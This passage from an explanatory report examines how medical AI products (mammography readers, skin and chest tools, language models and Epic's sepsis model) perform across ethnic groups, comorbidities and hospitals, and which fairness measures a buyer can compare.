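Some of the difference is expected because breast cancer is less common among Hispanic women, so each recall is less likely to find a cancer. The gain for Hispanic women was also only about 33 cancers, and Louis and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups in the effect of the AI. I would still want a hospital with many Hispanic patients to check its own recall rate.

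The before-and-after design can't separate the product's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in those months. Seven of the nine researchers work for DeepHealth, and the main results count Asian women, who had 48,552 mammograms, under "other race".

Three British tests found no clear gap either. In *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening*, Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025) used 306,839 past examinations from three screening services to simulate replacing the second human reader with a DeepHealth product whenever it agreed with the first. Detection would have fallen from 9.9 to 9.6 cancers per 1,000 among White women and from 8.0 to 7.9 among non-White women. Both changes were within the margin the researchers had set for "no worse".

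Only the London service supplied ethnicity data, and its "non-White" group combines 33,505 examinations of Asian women, 19,273 of Black women and 12,282 of women of mixed or other ethnicity. Pooling these groups could hide differences between them. In the Duke test, Black women had a higher false alarm rate than White women and Asian women had a lower one, so the average of the two could be close to White women's rate. At 8 cancers per 1,000 examinations, the examinations of Black women would include about 150 cancers, enough for a rough separate estimate.

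The other two British tests used Google's mammography system, which may not be on sale. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares it with the first human reader on 115,973 women and reports no systematic gap. The system failed the test in only one ethnic group, the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, where its sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the reader's. At the average cancer rate, that group would have had about 20 cancers, so the gap amounts to about one missed cancer.

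In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had 22 readers settle disagreements between Google's system and a human reader, using the records of 45,602 London women. The researchers found no notable difference by ethnicity. The largest shortfall, 6 percentage points of sensitivity, was in women with no recorded ethnicity, but that group had only 83 cancers, so it could be due to chance. Of the 29 subgroups, 25 had fewer than 300 cancers.

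Tests within one country give indirect evidence. *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System for Mammography* reports a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 89% in Japanese women, close to the 82% and 90% that earlier studies found elsewhere. But the Japanese figures exclude cancers that radiologists found hard to see. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* reports that Lunit's software and radiologists had similar sensitivity in 89,855 Korean women. Lunit is a Korean company, so this result shows how the product performs in its home population, and a hospital in Europe or Africa needs evidence from outside Korea.

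### Chest X-rays, brain scans and skin

There is far less evidence on other kinds of product. Walston and colleagues list studies that report results by race, including one of chest X-rays with 2,075 patients and two of brain CT with 360 and 1,236 patients. If 10% of the 1,236 patients were Black and 10% of those had a bleed, the sensitivity for Black patients would be calculated from about 12 people, and each missed bleed would lower it by about 8 percentage points.

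Research models can perform very differently across ethnic groups. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* tested a model for detecting obstructed airways on chest X-rays from North American patients. Its sensitivity was 32 points lower in Asian patients than in White patients, and its specificity was 14 points higher. Obstruction was rarer among the Asian patients, and the model flagged it less often in them. Matsuo and colleagues cite a chest X-ray model that was 10.7% to 11.6% worse at finding fluid around the lungs in Black patients. Neither result is direct evidence about the products that hospitals buy.

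Skin color can affect tools that judge skin lesions because it changes the contrast between a lesion and the skin around it. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) tested three models on 656 photographs they had assembled with biopsy results, 208 of them of the lightest skin types and 207 of the darkest. One of the models, ModelDerm, is available to outside users. Its AUROC for separating malignant from benign lesions was 0.64 on the lightest skin and 0.55 on the darkest, so it did poorly on both and barely better than guessing on dark skin. The test is four years old, and newer tools may do better.

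Skin cancer is also rare in people with dark skin, which makes proper testing slow. In 2024 the FDA authorized DermaSensor, a handheld device that uses light to assess suspicious lesions, and required the company to run further tests after launch in groups that had few melanomas in the original studies.

### Inferring race from a scan

Jones and Glocker's chest X-ray models could tell White from non-White patients, and models can also predict race from other kinds of scan. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that models trained to predict patients' self-reported race achieved an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms. Body mass index, breast density and the patients' diseases predicted race much less well, so the models were not relying on those alone. Nobody has fully explained what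 the models detect.

A model that can infer race doesn't necessarily use it. If it does, radiologists would have no way to notice it treating similar scans differently, because they can't see race on an X-ray.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that, among many chest X-ray models, those that captured more information about patients' race, sex and age tended to have larger performance gaps between groups. The researchers could shrink these gaps at the hospital that supplied the training data with little loss of accuracy, but the models that were fairest there were often not the fairest at other hospitals. Fairness carried over better in models that captured less demographic information. The study used research models, but its findings suggest that fairness results from a vendor's own test set may not hold at another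 hospital.

#### Why a gap can appear at one hospital and not another

Ethnic groups often differ in where they go for care, and so in which machines take their images. Google's system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of women imaged on an older one. Suppose a hospital has one clinic with each machine, and 80% of its Black patients but only 30% of its White patients use the clinic with the newer one. The system would then recall 10.0% of Black women and 7.7% of White women, even if its recall rate on each machine were the same for both groups. This gap would not appear at a hospital with a single machine.

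Equipment also affects the performance of products from companies other than Google. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial product on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three devices, comparing one threshold for all three with a separate threshold for each. In the invented hospital, a separate threshold for each machine would remove the ethnic gap without anyone needing to know a patient's ethnicity.

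Chest X-ray models can also recognize a hospital from the marker that labels the left or right side of the body, according to Carey's *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias*. If one hospital in the training data served mostly Black patients and recorded more disease, a model could learn to raise its score whenever that hospital's marker appeared. The marker would not help predict disease at the hospital that bought the product.

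### Language-model products

Buyers know least about the training data of language models. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, then adjust them with examples and ratings that they seldom publish. The product a hospital buys usually adds instructions and software from a second company. Nobody outside these companies can count how many of the patients described in the training text were Black, Roma or recent migrants.

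Researchers therefore test the output directly, often with a **swap test**. They change only the patient's stated identity in a written case, submit each version to the model and compare the answers. The medical facts stay the same, so any consistent difference comes from the identity.

Suppose researchers submit 1,000 chest pain cases to a language model twice, once describing the patient as White and once as Black, and ask whether the patient needs urgent tests. The model gives the same answer to both versions in 930 cases, recommends tests only for the White version in 45, and recommends them only for the Black version in 25. Some of these differences are noise, because language models often vary their answers even when the question is identical. But noise should favor each version about equally, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

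*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. Each case had 32 versions, one that gave no patient identity and 31 that each gave a different one. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers, and physicians' judgments served as a baseline.

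The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the same patients without a label. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often as the physicians thought appropriate. They also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled as having a high income. The bias therefore sometimes meant more care, and an unnecessary invasive procedure can harm a patient as much as a missed one. Developers have since replaced most models of that generation, and a hospital can't assume that the replacements behave the same way.

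#### What a swap test can't show

The swap test is cheap and needs no follow-up of patients. It also works for very small groups, because researchers can assign any identity to as many cases as they like. But it measures only whether changing the label changes the model's output, so a model that gives everybody the same wrong answer passes.

Some differences are justified. A patient's country of birth is relevant to the risk of tuberculosis or hepatitis B, so a model that ignored it could miss a diagnosis. A swap test can't distinguish a stereotype from a sensible use of information unless physicians judge each version.

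The most serious limit of swap tests is that real patients' records differ in much more than an ethnicity label. A record may contain a short history because the hospital had no interpreter, fewer test results because clinicians ordered fewer tests, or a falsely high pulse oximeter reading. A model could pass every swap test and still do worse for these patients because it handles incomplete or inaccurate records badly.

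Changing how a case is written makes a test somewhat closer to real records. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered patients' messages without changing the medical content, for example by adding typing errors and extra spaces like those of someone with limited English. Across all the alterations, the four models tested became about 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage the problem themselves.

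AI scribes need a different test because their input is speech, so swapping the ethnicity label in a written record would not reveal unequal performance. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems on interviews with Black and White Americans. The systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, but the gap may not have closed. A hospital can check by comparing recordings with the scribe's drafts for patients with different accents.

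### The trouble with ethnic categories

All of these tests use ethnic categories whose meaning varies from place to place. "Asian" in British health statistics refers mostly to people with family origins in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, while in the United States it also includes large Chinese, Filipino, Vietnamese and Korean populations. This may partly explain why the mammography results appear to conflict. The product at Duke raised fewer false alarms in Asian women than in White women, whereas Google's system somewhat overestimated risk in British Asian women, though mostly at scores outside the range the researchers used. The products also differ, so neither result predicts how a third product would perform in either population.

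Ethnic categories also change. Were and colleagues point out that the US government recently added a "Middle Eastern or North African" category for people it had mostly counted as White. A vendor's older test data can't be split that way unless someone recorded more detail at the time. Some patients identify with several categories or none, and the recorded category may depend on whether the patient or a receptionist filled in the form.

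Errors in recorded ethnicity usually make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a product falsely flags 14% of Black women and 10% of White women, and one in five women in each recorded group belongs to the other. The hospital would measure 13.2% and 10.8%, a gap of 2.4 percentage points instead of 4.

Even when a patient's ethnicity is recorded accurately, it is only a rough guide to why a model fails. Race does not correspond to distinct genetic groups, and Were and colleagues cite a model for predicting deaths in hospital that became more accurate for Black patients when its developers added information such as income, language, education and location. A gap in performance between ethnic groups may therefore come from differences in living conditions or access to care, which a vendor could sometimes measure directly.

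Migrants are hard to identify in any of these datasets. A Black woman who moved from Nigeria to London at 58 and one born in London have the same broad ethnicity label, but the first may have no earlier mammograms in the archive and no record of illnesses treated abroad. Google's system did particularly well on women's first screening, when there are no earlier images to compare. It recalled 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first human reader, and found slightly more cancers. This is encouraging for newly arrived women, but it may not hold for a first screening at 65, because most British women have theirs in their early fifties.

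Vendors often describe their data by country, which is easier to record than ethnicity. A buyer can infer something about the equipment and screening policy from a label such as "Germany", but not whether the data included any women of Turkish origin. Scans from Turkey would show how a product performs on women living there, with Turkish machines and referral habits, but would give less information about its performance on women of Turkish origin in Germany.

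### How much the tests can settle

The mammography results conflict less than they seem to, because Nguyen and colleagues tested software alone, while Louis, Oberije, Warren and their colleagues tested arrangements in which people could overrule it. In the London study, the combination of a human reader and Google's system flagged 11.8% of women without cancer. That share fell to 3.2% after pairs of readers reviewed the disputed cases. A product could raise more false alarms in one ethnic group and still produce equal recall rates if readers discard the extra ones. Recall rates might become unequal at a hospital that gives its radiologists less time to check, or uses the software to decide which mammograms get a second look.

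The evidence supports a fairly confident conclusion that mammography products can be added to careful human reading without a large loss of detection in the broad ethnic groups studied, but it doesn't support the same conclusion for each group separately. The study by Warren and colleagues included 4,104 Black women, who would have had about 65 cancers at the average rate. A sensitivity near 50%, measured on 65 cancers, is uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction. For women of mixed ethnicity, with about 18 cancers, the sensitivity estimate is almost uninformative.

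False alarms are much easier to measure than missed disease, because nearly everyone screened is healthy. The Duke test found a difference in false alarms between groups of about 1,300 women, and many hospitals could assemble groups that size from their own archives. Measuring missed disease takes far more patients, and published tests of chest X-ray, brain CT and skin products mostly include too few to rule out a serious gap. When a vendor reports that its product performs equally well in every ethnic group, the buyer should ask how many patients in each group had the disease.

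## Patients with several illnesses: what sepsis prediction shows

A few published tests of commercial products give results by ethnicity, but almost none give them by comorbidity. The closest evidence comes from studies of Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals have bought and several teams have tested. Many patients who develop sepsis are old and already have kidney disease, cancer or heart disease, and these illnesses affect the same measurements a sepsis model uses.

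### How an old illness imitates or hides a new one

No single test confirms sepsis. Most researchers use a definition called Sepsis-3. It requires that a clinician suspected an infection, which shows in the records as a culture and antibiotics ordered at about the same time. The patient's SOFA score, which measures organ dysfunction, must also have risen by at least two points. SOFA gives up to four points to each of six systems: lungs, circulation, liver, blood clotting, kidneys and nervous system.

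Suppose two women arrive at an emergency department with a cough and a creatinine level of 2.5 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear, and this level scores two SOFA points. The first woman's level was 0.8 last month, so her kidneys are failing now and she may well have sepsis. The second has chronic kidney disease, and her level is always about 2.5. A model that receives only today's result can't distinguish between them. Researchers who have no earlier result often assume a starting score of zero, so if the second woman's doctor orders a culture and antibiotics for a chest infection, the training data may wrongly label her as having sepsis.

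Other illnesses, or the drugs used to treat them, hide sepsis instead of imitating it. Chemotherapy lowers the white blood cell count, which normally rises in an infection, and beta blockers, a common heart medicine, keep the pulse low. *In-hospital survival characteristics and predictive model for patients with malignant tumors* notes that infections often look atypical in cancer patients, and that SOFA was developed mainly on intensive care patients without cancer.

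Chaganti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance of deep-learning-based sepsis*, measured how chronic illness affected the performance of a model that is not for sale. They trained it on routine blood tests, vital signs, age and sex from the first 24 hours of emergency admissions at an American hospital, then broke down its results by illness.

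| Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 84% | 80% | 36% |
| Chronic or underlying kidney disease | 90% | 48% | 23% |
| Bleeding or clotting disorder | 90% | 53% | 45% |
| Chronic or underlying liver disease | 84% | 70% | 35% |

The model rarely missed sepsis in patients with kidney disease, but it flagged more than half of those without sepsis. The positive predictive value can hide such a problem, as with the chest X-ray tool in young children. It was higher in patients with bleeding or clotting disorders than in patients overall, even though the model falsely flagged 47% of them, compared with 20% overall. The value was higher because sepsis was more common in that group (about 30%, judging from the published figures, against 12% overall).

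A separate threshold for kidney patients would recover only part of the loss. If the scores of septic and non-septic patients follow bell curves of equal width, the figures in the table imply an AUROC of about 0.81 for kidney patients and 0.90 for all patients, the latter matching the measured value. Raising the threshold for kidney patients until their sensitivity fell to 84% would then increase their specificity from 48% to about 59%, closing about a third of the specificity gap. The rest would remain because septic and non-septic kidney patients have similar blood results, as in the marker example, where a second illness narrowed the difference between infected and uninfected patients.

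The definition of sepsis used to train a model also affects its performance. Chaganti and colleagues compared Sepsis-3 with the Adult Sepsis Event, a stricter definition from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that requires at least four days of antibiotics and a larger change in organ function. Only 52% of the 10,175 patients who met Sepsis-3 also met the stricter definition. Those who met only Sepsis-3 more often had chronic kidney, liver or clotting disorders, so some of them probably never had sepsis. Training on the stricter definition raised specificity in kidney patients from 46% to 60% but lowered sensitivity from 90% to 84%. A hospital could get most of this change by raising the model's alert threshold instead.

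#### Common as a group, rare in each combination

A training set can include many people with several illnesses and still have very few with any particular combination. Suppose a vendor has 100,000 records, and kidney disease, cancer and heart failure each affect 10% of patients independently. Then 1,000 patients have any given pair of these illnesses and 100 have all three. If 7% of those 100 develop sepsis, the model has seven cases to learn from. Real illnesses cluster, so the real number of cases would be higher, but it shrinks quickly as conditions are added. A list of 18 chronic conditions allows 153 pairs and 816 sets of three.

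According to *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups Using Machine*, the relationship between routine measurements and sepsis may vary with a patient's combination of other illnesses, and a single model for all patients can obscure this. The mix of illnesses in the training data depends on where the vendor collected it. A referral center that treats transplant and cancer patients will supply many more complicated cases than a small community hospital.

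### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. It was a weighted sum, like the Deterioration Index, and Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

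Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on about 38,500 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model raised an alert on nearly one patient in five, and 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases, or about 1,700 patients.

Much of the difference comes from how Epic defined sepsis. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well against that definition by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, and antibiotic orders were among the inputs to Epic's model. Karandeep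 Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis. He objected to the definition because "we know that clinicians miss sepsis."

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites two further results that fit this explanation. A hospital that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes measured an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, at the top of Epic's range. A second Michigan study, which used a clinical definition, measured 0.62. That fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only the scores from before treatment began.

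### Nine hospitals, one model

A bad label can explain why version 1 generally performed worse than expected, but not why it did much worse at some hospitals than at others. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) examined this variation using more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network, from January 2020 to June 2022. The model was less accurate at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, writes that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. Lyons and colleagues concluded that such models "may be most useful at lower-acuity hospitals," meaning those with less severely ill patients.

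Patel and colleagues later obtained the separate results for each hospital:

| Hospital | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

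Across the nine hospitals, the correlation between the share of patients with sepsis and the AUROC is −0.80, but it depends heavily on hospitals A and B. Among the other seven it is only −0.21, and hospital H had a lower AUROC than three hospitals with a higher share of sepsis. The hospitals differ in many ways besides their patients' illnesses, and it is hard to separate the causes with only nine of them.

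A model can be less accurate at hospitals with many cancer patients without being less accurate in the cancer patients themselves. Those hospitals might, for example, order blood cultures more readily, which changes who counts as septic. Settling the question would require comparing patients with and without cancer inside the same hospital, and the published letter's main finding is about hospitals. Still, the finding agrees with what Chaganti and colleagues saw in individual patients, and the difference between 0.72 and 0.54 is large. At hospital A, which had more encounters than any other, the model was little better than guessing.

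#### The pooled result and Epic's reply

Patel and colleagues combined the nine hospitals with the two Michigan studies and calculated an AUROC of 0.65 for version 1, with an uncertainty range of 0.61 to 0.70. The pooled data cover 922,754 encounters from only two hospital networks and exclude the study that measured 0.83 with diagnosis codes. The figure is a good guide to how the model generally performs against clinical definitions of sepsis at large American hospitals, but it doesn't reliably show how the model performs at any one of them.

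Epic replied that the studies mostly evaluated its first-generation models. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson said that the current sepsis model can adapt to local patients, that researchers had independently validated it at four health systems, and that Epic already advises customers to test and customize its tools.

The reply is fair but incomplete, because many hospitals were still using the old model. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organizations with 731 hospitals on version 2 and more than 100 organizations on version 1. The pooled result still applied to the hospitals on version 1.

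### Version 2, tuned on each buyer's records

Version 2, released in 2022, is a different kind of model that adds up the results of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It uses 66 inputs, and Epic trained it on sepsis cases identified by the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. A hospital can also refit it on its own past patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters.

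Epic's spokesperson was referring to the validation in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which followed 227,091 adult encounters at four health systems in the months after each switched to version 2. Because the systems had different thresholds, the researchers compared the other measures at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each system.

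| Health system | Type | Share with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Tertiary center | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | Tertiary center | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | Six academic and community hospitals | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
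| MetroHealth, Cleveland | Safety-net hospital | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

(A tertiary center takes complicated cases that other hospitals refer to it. A safety-net hospital treats everyone, including people who can't pay.)

These results are much better than version 1's. The old model kept running in the background on the same patients and did worse at every site, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, so this time its figures were about right on average.

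But the pattern across hospitals matches the one Lyons and colleagues described. The two tertiary centers had the lowest AUROCs. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have falsely flagged 17% of its other patients and MetroHealth 4%. A hospital also can't use another hospital's threshold, even when each has refitted the model. Michigan could catch 60% of its cases with a threshold of 14, but would have caught well under 60% with Emory's threshold of 37.

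The figures exclude anyone who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises ignoring scores from that hour unless one is available. This removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting those cases as missed would lower the sensitivity from 60% to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. The harm is probably smaller than that suggests, because clinicians had already suspected an infection in these patients.

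#### Why the tertiary centers did worse

Patients with several illnesses stay longer, and a longer stay gives a model more chances to raise a false alarm. Version 2 calculates a score every 15 minutes. The typical patient had 93 scores at Michigan and 83 in Oregon, compared with 16 at Emory and 11 at MetroHealth. If each score for a patient without sepsis had an independent one in 500 chance of crossing the threshold, 17% of these patients would trigger at least one alert over 93 scores, compared with 2% over 11 scores. Scores taken 15 minutes apart are far from independent, so the real effect is smaller.

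Longer stays can't account for all of the gap, because it remained when Wong and colleagues judged each score separately by whether sepsis followed within four hours. The AUROC was 0.75 at Michigan and 0.82 in Oregon, against 0.86 at both Emory and MetroHealth.

The timing of sepsis is another possible cause. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Sepsis that starts on a ward, in someone already being treated for something else, is harder to predict. The tertiary centers' difficulty may therefore partly reflect comorbidity, though Wong and colleagues did not measure it directly. They used length of stay and death rates as indicators of how complicated patients were.

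### What the fairness audit left out

Wong and colleagues also checked version 2 for unequal performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. For each group they reported the sepsis rate, the spread of scores and the AUROC. Accuracy closely followed the sepsis rate, and they saw no sign that any of the four traits made a further difference.

The audit did not split patients by comorbidity, a serious omission because the same study gives patient complexity as a likely reason for the differences between hospitals. Groups with more sepsis tend to be older and to have more chronic illness, so the link between the model's performance and the sepsis rate could well be hiding an effect of comorbidity. If the model ranks 80-year-olds poorly, their alerts are unreliable whether the cause is age, sepsis rate or kidney disease.

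Groups with nearly equal AUROCs can also have very different sensitivity, and the audit did not compare sensitivity at a common threshold. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found such a difference when they tested version 2 at three hospitals near Boston, reported in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The AUROC was 0.87 in patients under 34 and 0.86 in those aged 34 to 69, but at a threshold of 25 the model caught 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group (19 of 54) and 59% in the older one.

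Sepsis-3 also has the weakness of any label that depends on what staff did. If chemotherapy masks a patient's sepsis so that both clinicians and the model miss it, the model's failure to alert counts as correct. A false alarm in a kidney patient also counts as correct if her doctor orders a culture and antibiotics for a minor infection. Both errors are most likely in patients with several illnesses, and both make the model's performance in these patients look better than it is.

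#### The model without local tuning

All four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had refitted version 2 before switching it on, so their results don't show how the model performs as Epic supplies it. That matters to smaller hospitals, which may not have 35,000 encounters to refit it on. Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned model on 31,951 hospital visits between August and October 2024, without showing staff the scores.

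At the threshold of 25, which Epic recommended for a first evaluation, the untuned model caught 62% of sepsis cases, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.86, within the range of the tuned versions. This doesn't show that tuning is useless, because nobody has published a comparison of the tuned and untuned versions on the same patients, and the Boston hospitals had less sepsis than the tertiary centers in the other study.

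The untuned model did much worse in patients over 69, with an AUROC of 0.75 and a specificity of 68%, compared with a specificity of 91% at ages 34 to 69. Patients over 69 made up a quarter of the hospital visits and about 60% of the false alarms. The model's positive predictive value in this group was almost normal, at 13.7%, because sepsis was more than twice as common among them. Tuttle and colleagues did not split the results by comorbidity either, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is due to age and how much to the illnesses that come with it. In the Dutch study of PREDICT, comorbidity explained most of what looked like an effect of age.

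The usual way of testing these models may also overstate their performance. Like most researchers, Tuttle and colleagues first used only the highest score from each hospital visit. They then repeated the test hour by hour, taking the highest score of the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis followed in the next eight. The average AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues reported better results for individual scores, but they used tuned models and a different averaging method.

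When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. Patients who eventually developed sepsis had often triggered an early false alarm, which suppressed the later, correct one. This would be especially likely to happen to patients whose chronic illness sets off an alert on arrival.

### Bias or a harder problem?

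Sepsis prediction can be worse in patients with several illnesses because the model is biased, meaning it was built with the wrong training patients, label or threshold. It can also be worse because sepsis is harder to detect in these patients, when the model's measurements barely distinguish those who have it from those who don't. A better product using the same measurements would narrow only the gap caused by bias.

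Comparing two models on the same patients can help, because the patients are equally hard for both. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 at one of the four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues, and version 2 scored at least 0.82 at all four. Version 2 therefore gained at least 0.17 at that system, so a large part of version 1's failure was avoidable, and the label was probably a major cause. The difference between tertiary centers and other hospitals remains in version 2.

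A model that a hospital network builds for itself gives further evidence, because its errors can't come from training on a vendor's patients elsewhere. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical*, 2025) trained a model on patients in general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals to predict death in hospital within two weeks, then tested it on later patients from the same hospitals. The table also gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity.

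| Diagnosis group | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious and parasitic diseases | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Circulatory diseases | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Respiratory diseases | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Cancers | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Other health factors, mostly palliative care | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The model was worse at ranking cancer patients by risk than patients with circulatory disease, although both groups came from the hospitals that supplied the training data. This suggests that cancer patients are intrinsically harder to rank, or at least that an unfamiliar population isn't the cause. The AUPRC was higher for cancer (0.42) than for circulatory disease (0.38), but it tends to be higher where deaths are more common, so it doesn't show that the model separates cancer patients better. Even so, alerts for cancer patients might be right just as often as those for patients with circulatory disease.

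These groups are based on diagnoses, and the researchers did not count how many illnesses each patient had. Adding 18 chronic conditions to the model's inputs kept the results balanced between groups. Adding diagnosis codes made the model more accurate overall but widened the gaps between groups, so the researchers left the codes out. Neither addition made prediction easy in the groups where it was hard.

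The Toronto data also contain signs of ordinary training-data bias. Models trained at the academic hospitals worked at the community hospitals, but not the other way round. In patients aged 65 or over, a model trained at community hospitals lost 0.05 of AUROC when used at academic hospitals. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by about 0.04 in both types of hospital. These results would be expected if the academic hospitals' records included patients like those at the community hospitals as well as more complicated ones. A model that a vendor trained mostly on community hospitals would then perform worse at referral centers.

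Sepsis can also be harder to predict in some parts of a hospital system than in others. In a silent test of version 2 at Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, even though the health system had tuned the model on its own patients. They attribute the differences to risk compression, the difficulty of ranking people who are all gravely ill, which also affected the End-of-Life Care Index in cancer patients. Wards at a tertiary center, where many patients have several illnesses, probably fall between the emergency department and intensive care in difficulty.

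Part of the error in cancer patients looks more like the result of a threshold set too high. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model for cancer* describes an earlier test of Epic's End-of-Life Care Index in hospitalized cancer patients, which used clinicians' judgment as the standard. The index had a sensitivity of 28% and a positive predictive value of 88%, so most of its alerts were correct, but it missed most of the patients whom clinicians considered at risk. A lower threshold for cancer patients would catch more of them with an acceptable number of false alarms.

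Version 1's poor results owed a lot to its label, which Epic has since replaced. In the study by Chaganti and colleagues, a better threshold would remove about a third of the extra false alarms in kidney patients. The rest come from overlapping blood results, and they are hard to avoid only for a model with those particular inputs. A creatinine result from a month earlier, which hospitals often have on file, would have immediately distinguished the two women in the emergency department.

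## Which measures to compare between subgroups

A gap between subgroups can show up on one measure but not another. In the Boston test of Epic's sepsis model, two age groups had nearly the same AUROC but very different sensitivity. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) lists 63 measures, only 19 of them designed for health care. Six comparisons cover most of what a hospital needs.

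### What each comparison shows

| Measure | Question to answer for each subgroup | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | What share of ill patients does the model flag? | Uses where a miss is the main danger, such as sepsis alerts |
| False-positive rate (100% minus specificity) | What share of patients without the condition does it flag? | Screening, where a false alarm can lead to a biopsy |
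| Positive predictive value | What share of flagged patients are ill? | Alerts that staff must answer in person |
| Calibration | Do predicted risks match what happens? | Scores that allocate a scarce service or guide treatment |
| AUROC | How often does an ill patient score higher than a well one? | Comparing products before anyone sets a threshold |
| Net benefit | Do the correct alerts outweigh the false ones? | Deciding whether to use the model at all |

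Software that moves suspected brain bleeds up the radiologist's queue does most harm when it misses a bleed, so sensitivity is the first measure to compare. Imaging researchers often compare underdiagnosis rates, which count missed cases instead of detected ones. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* defines this rate as the share of patients with disease whose X-ray the model labels "No Finding".

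Calibration matters most when a hospital uses a score to decide who gets a limited service. Suppose a hospital has 30 places in a home-monitoring programme and offers them to the patients with the highest predicted risk. If the model overstates risk in one ethnic group, members of that group will get places ahead of patients who are more likely to deteriorate.

AUROC would not reveal this fault. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* recommends measures like AUROC because clinicians often use risk scores to rank patients. But a subgroup's AUROC compares its members only with one another. If the model scored all of them ten points too low, their AUROC would stay the same, even though they would all move down the hospital's shared list.

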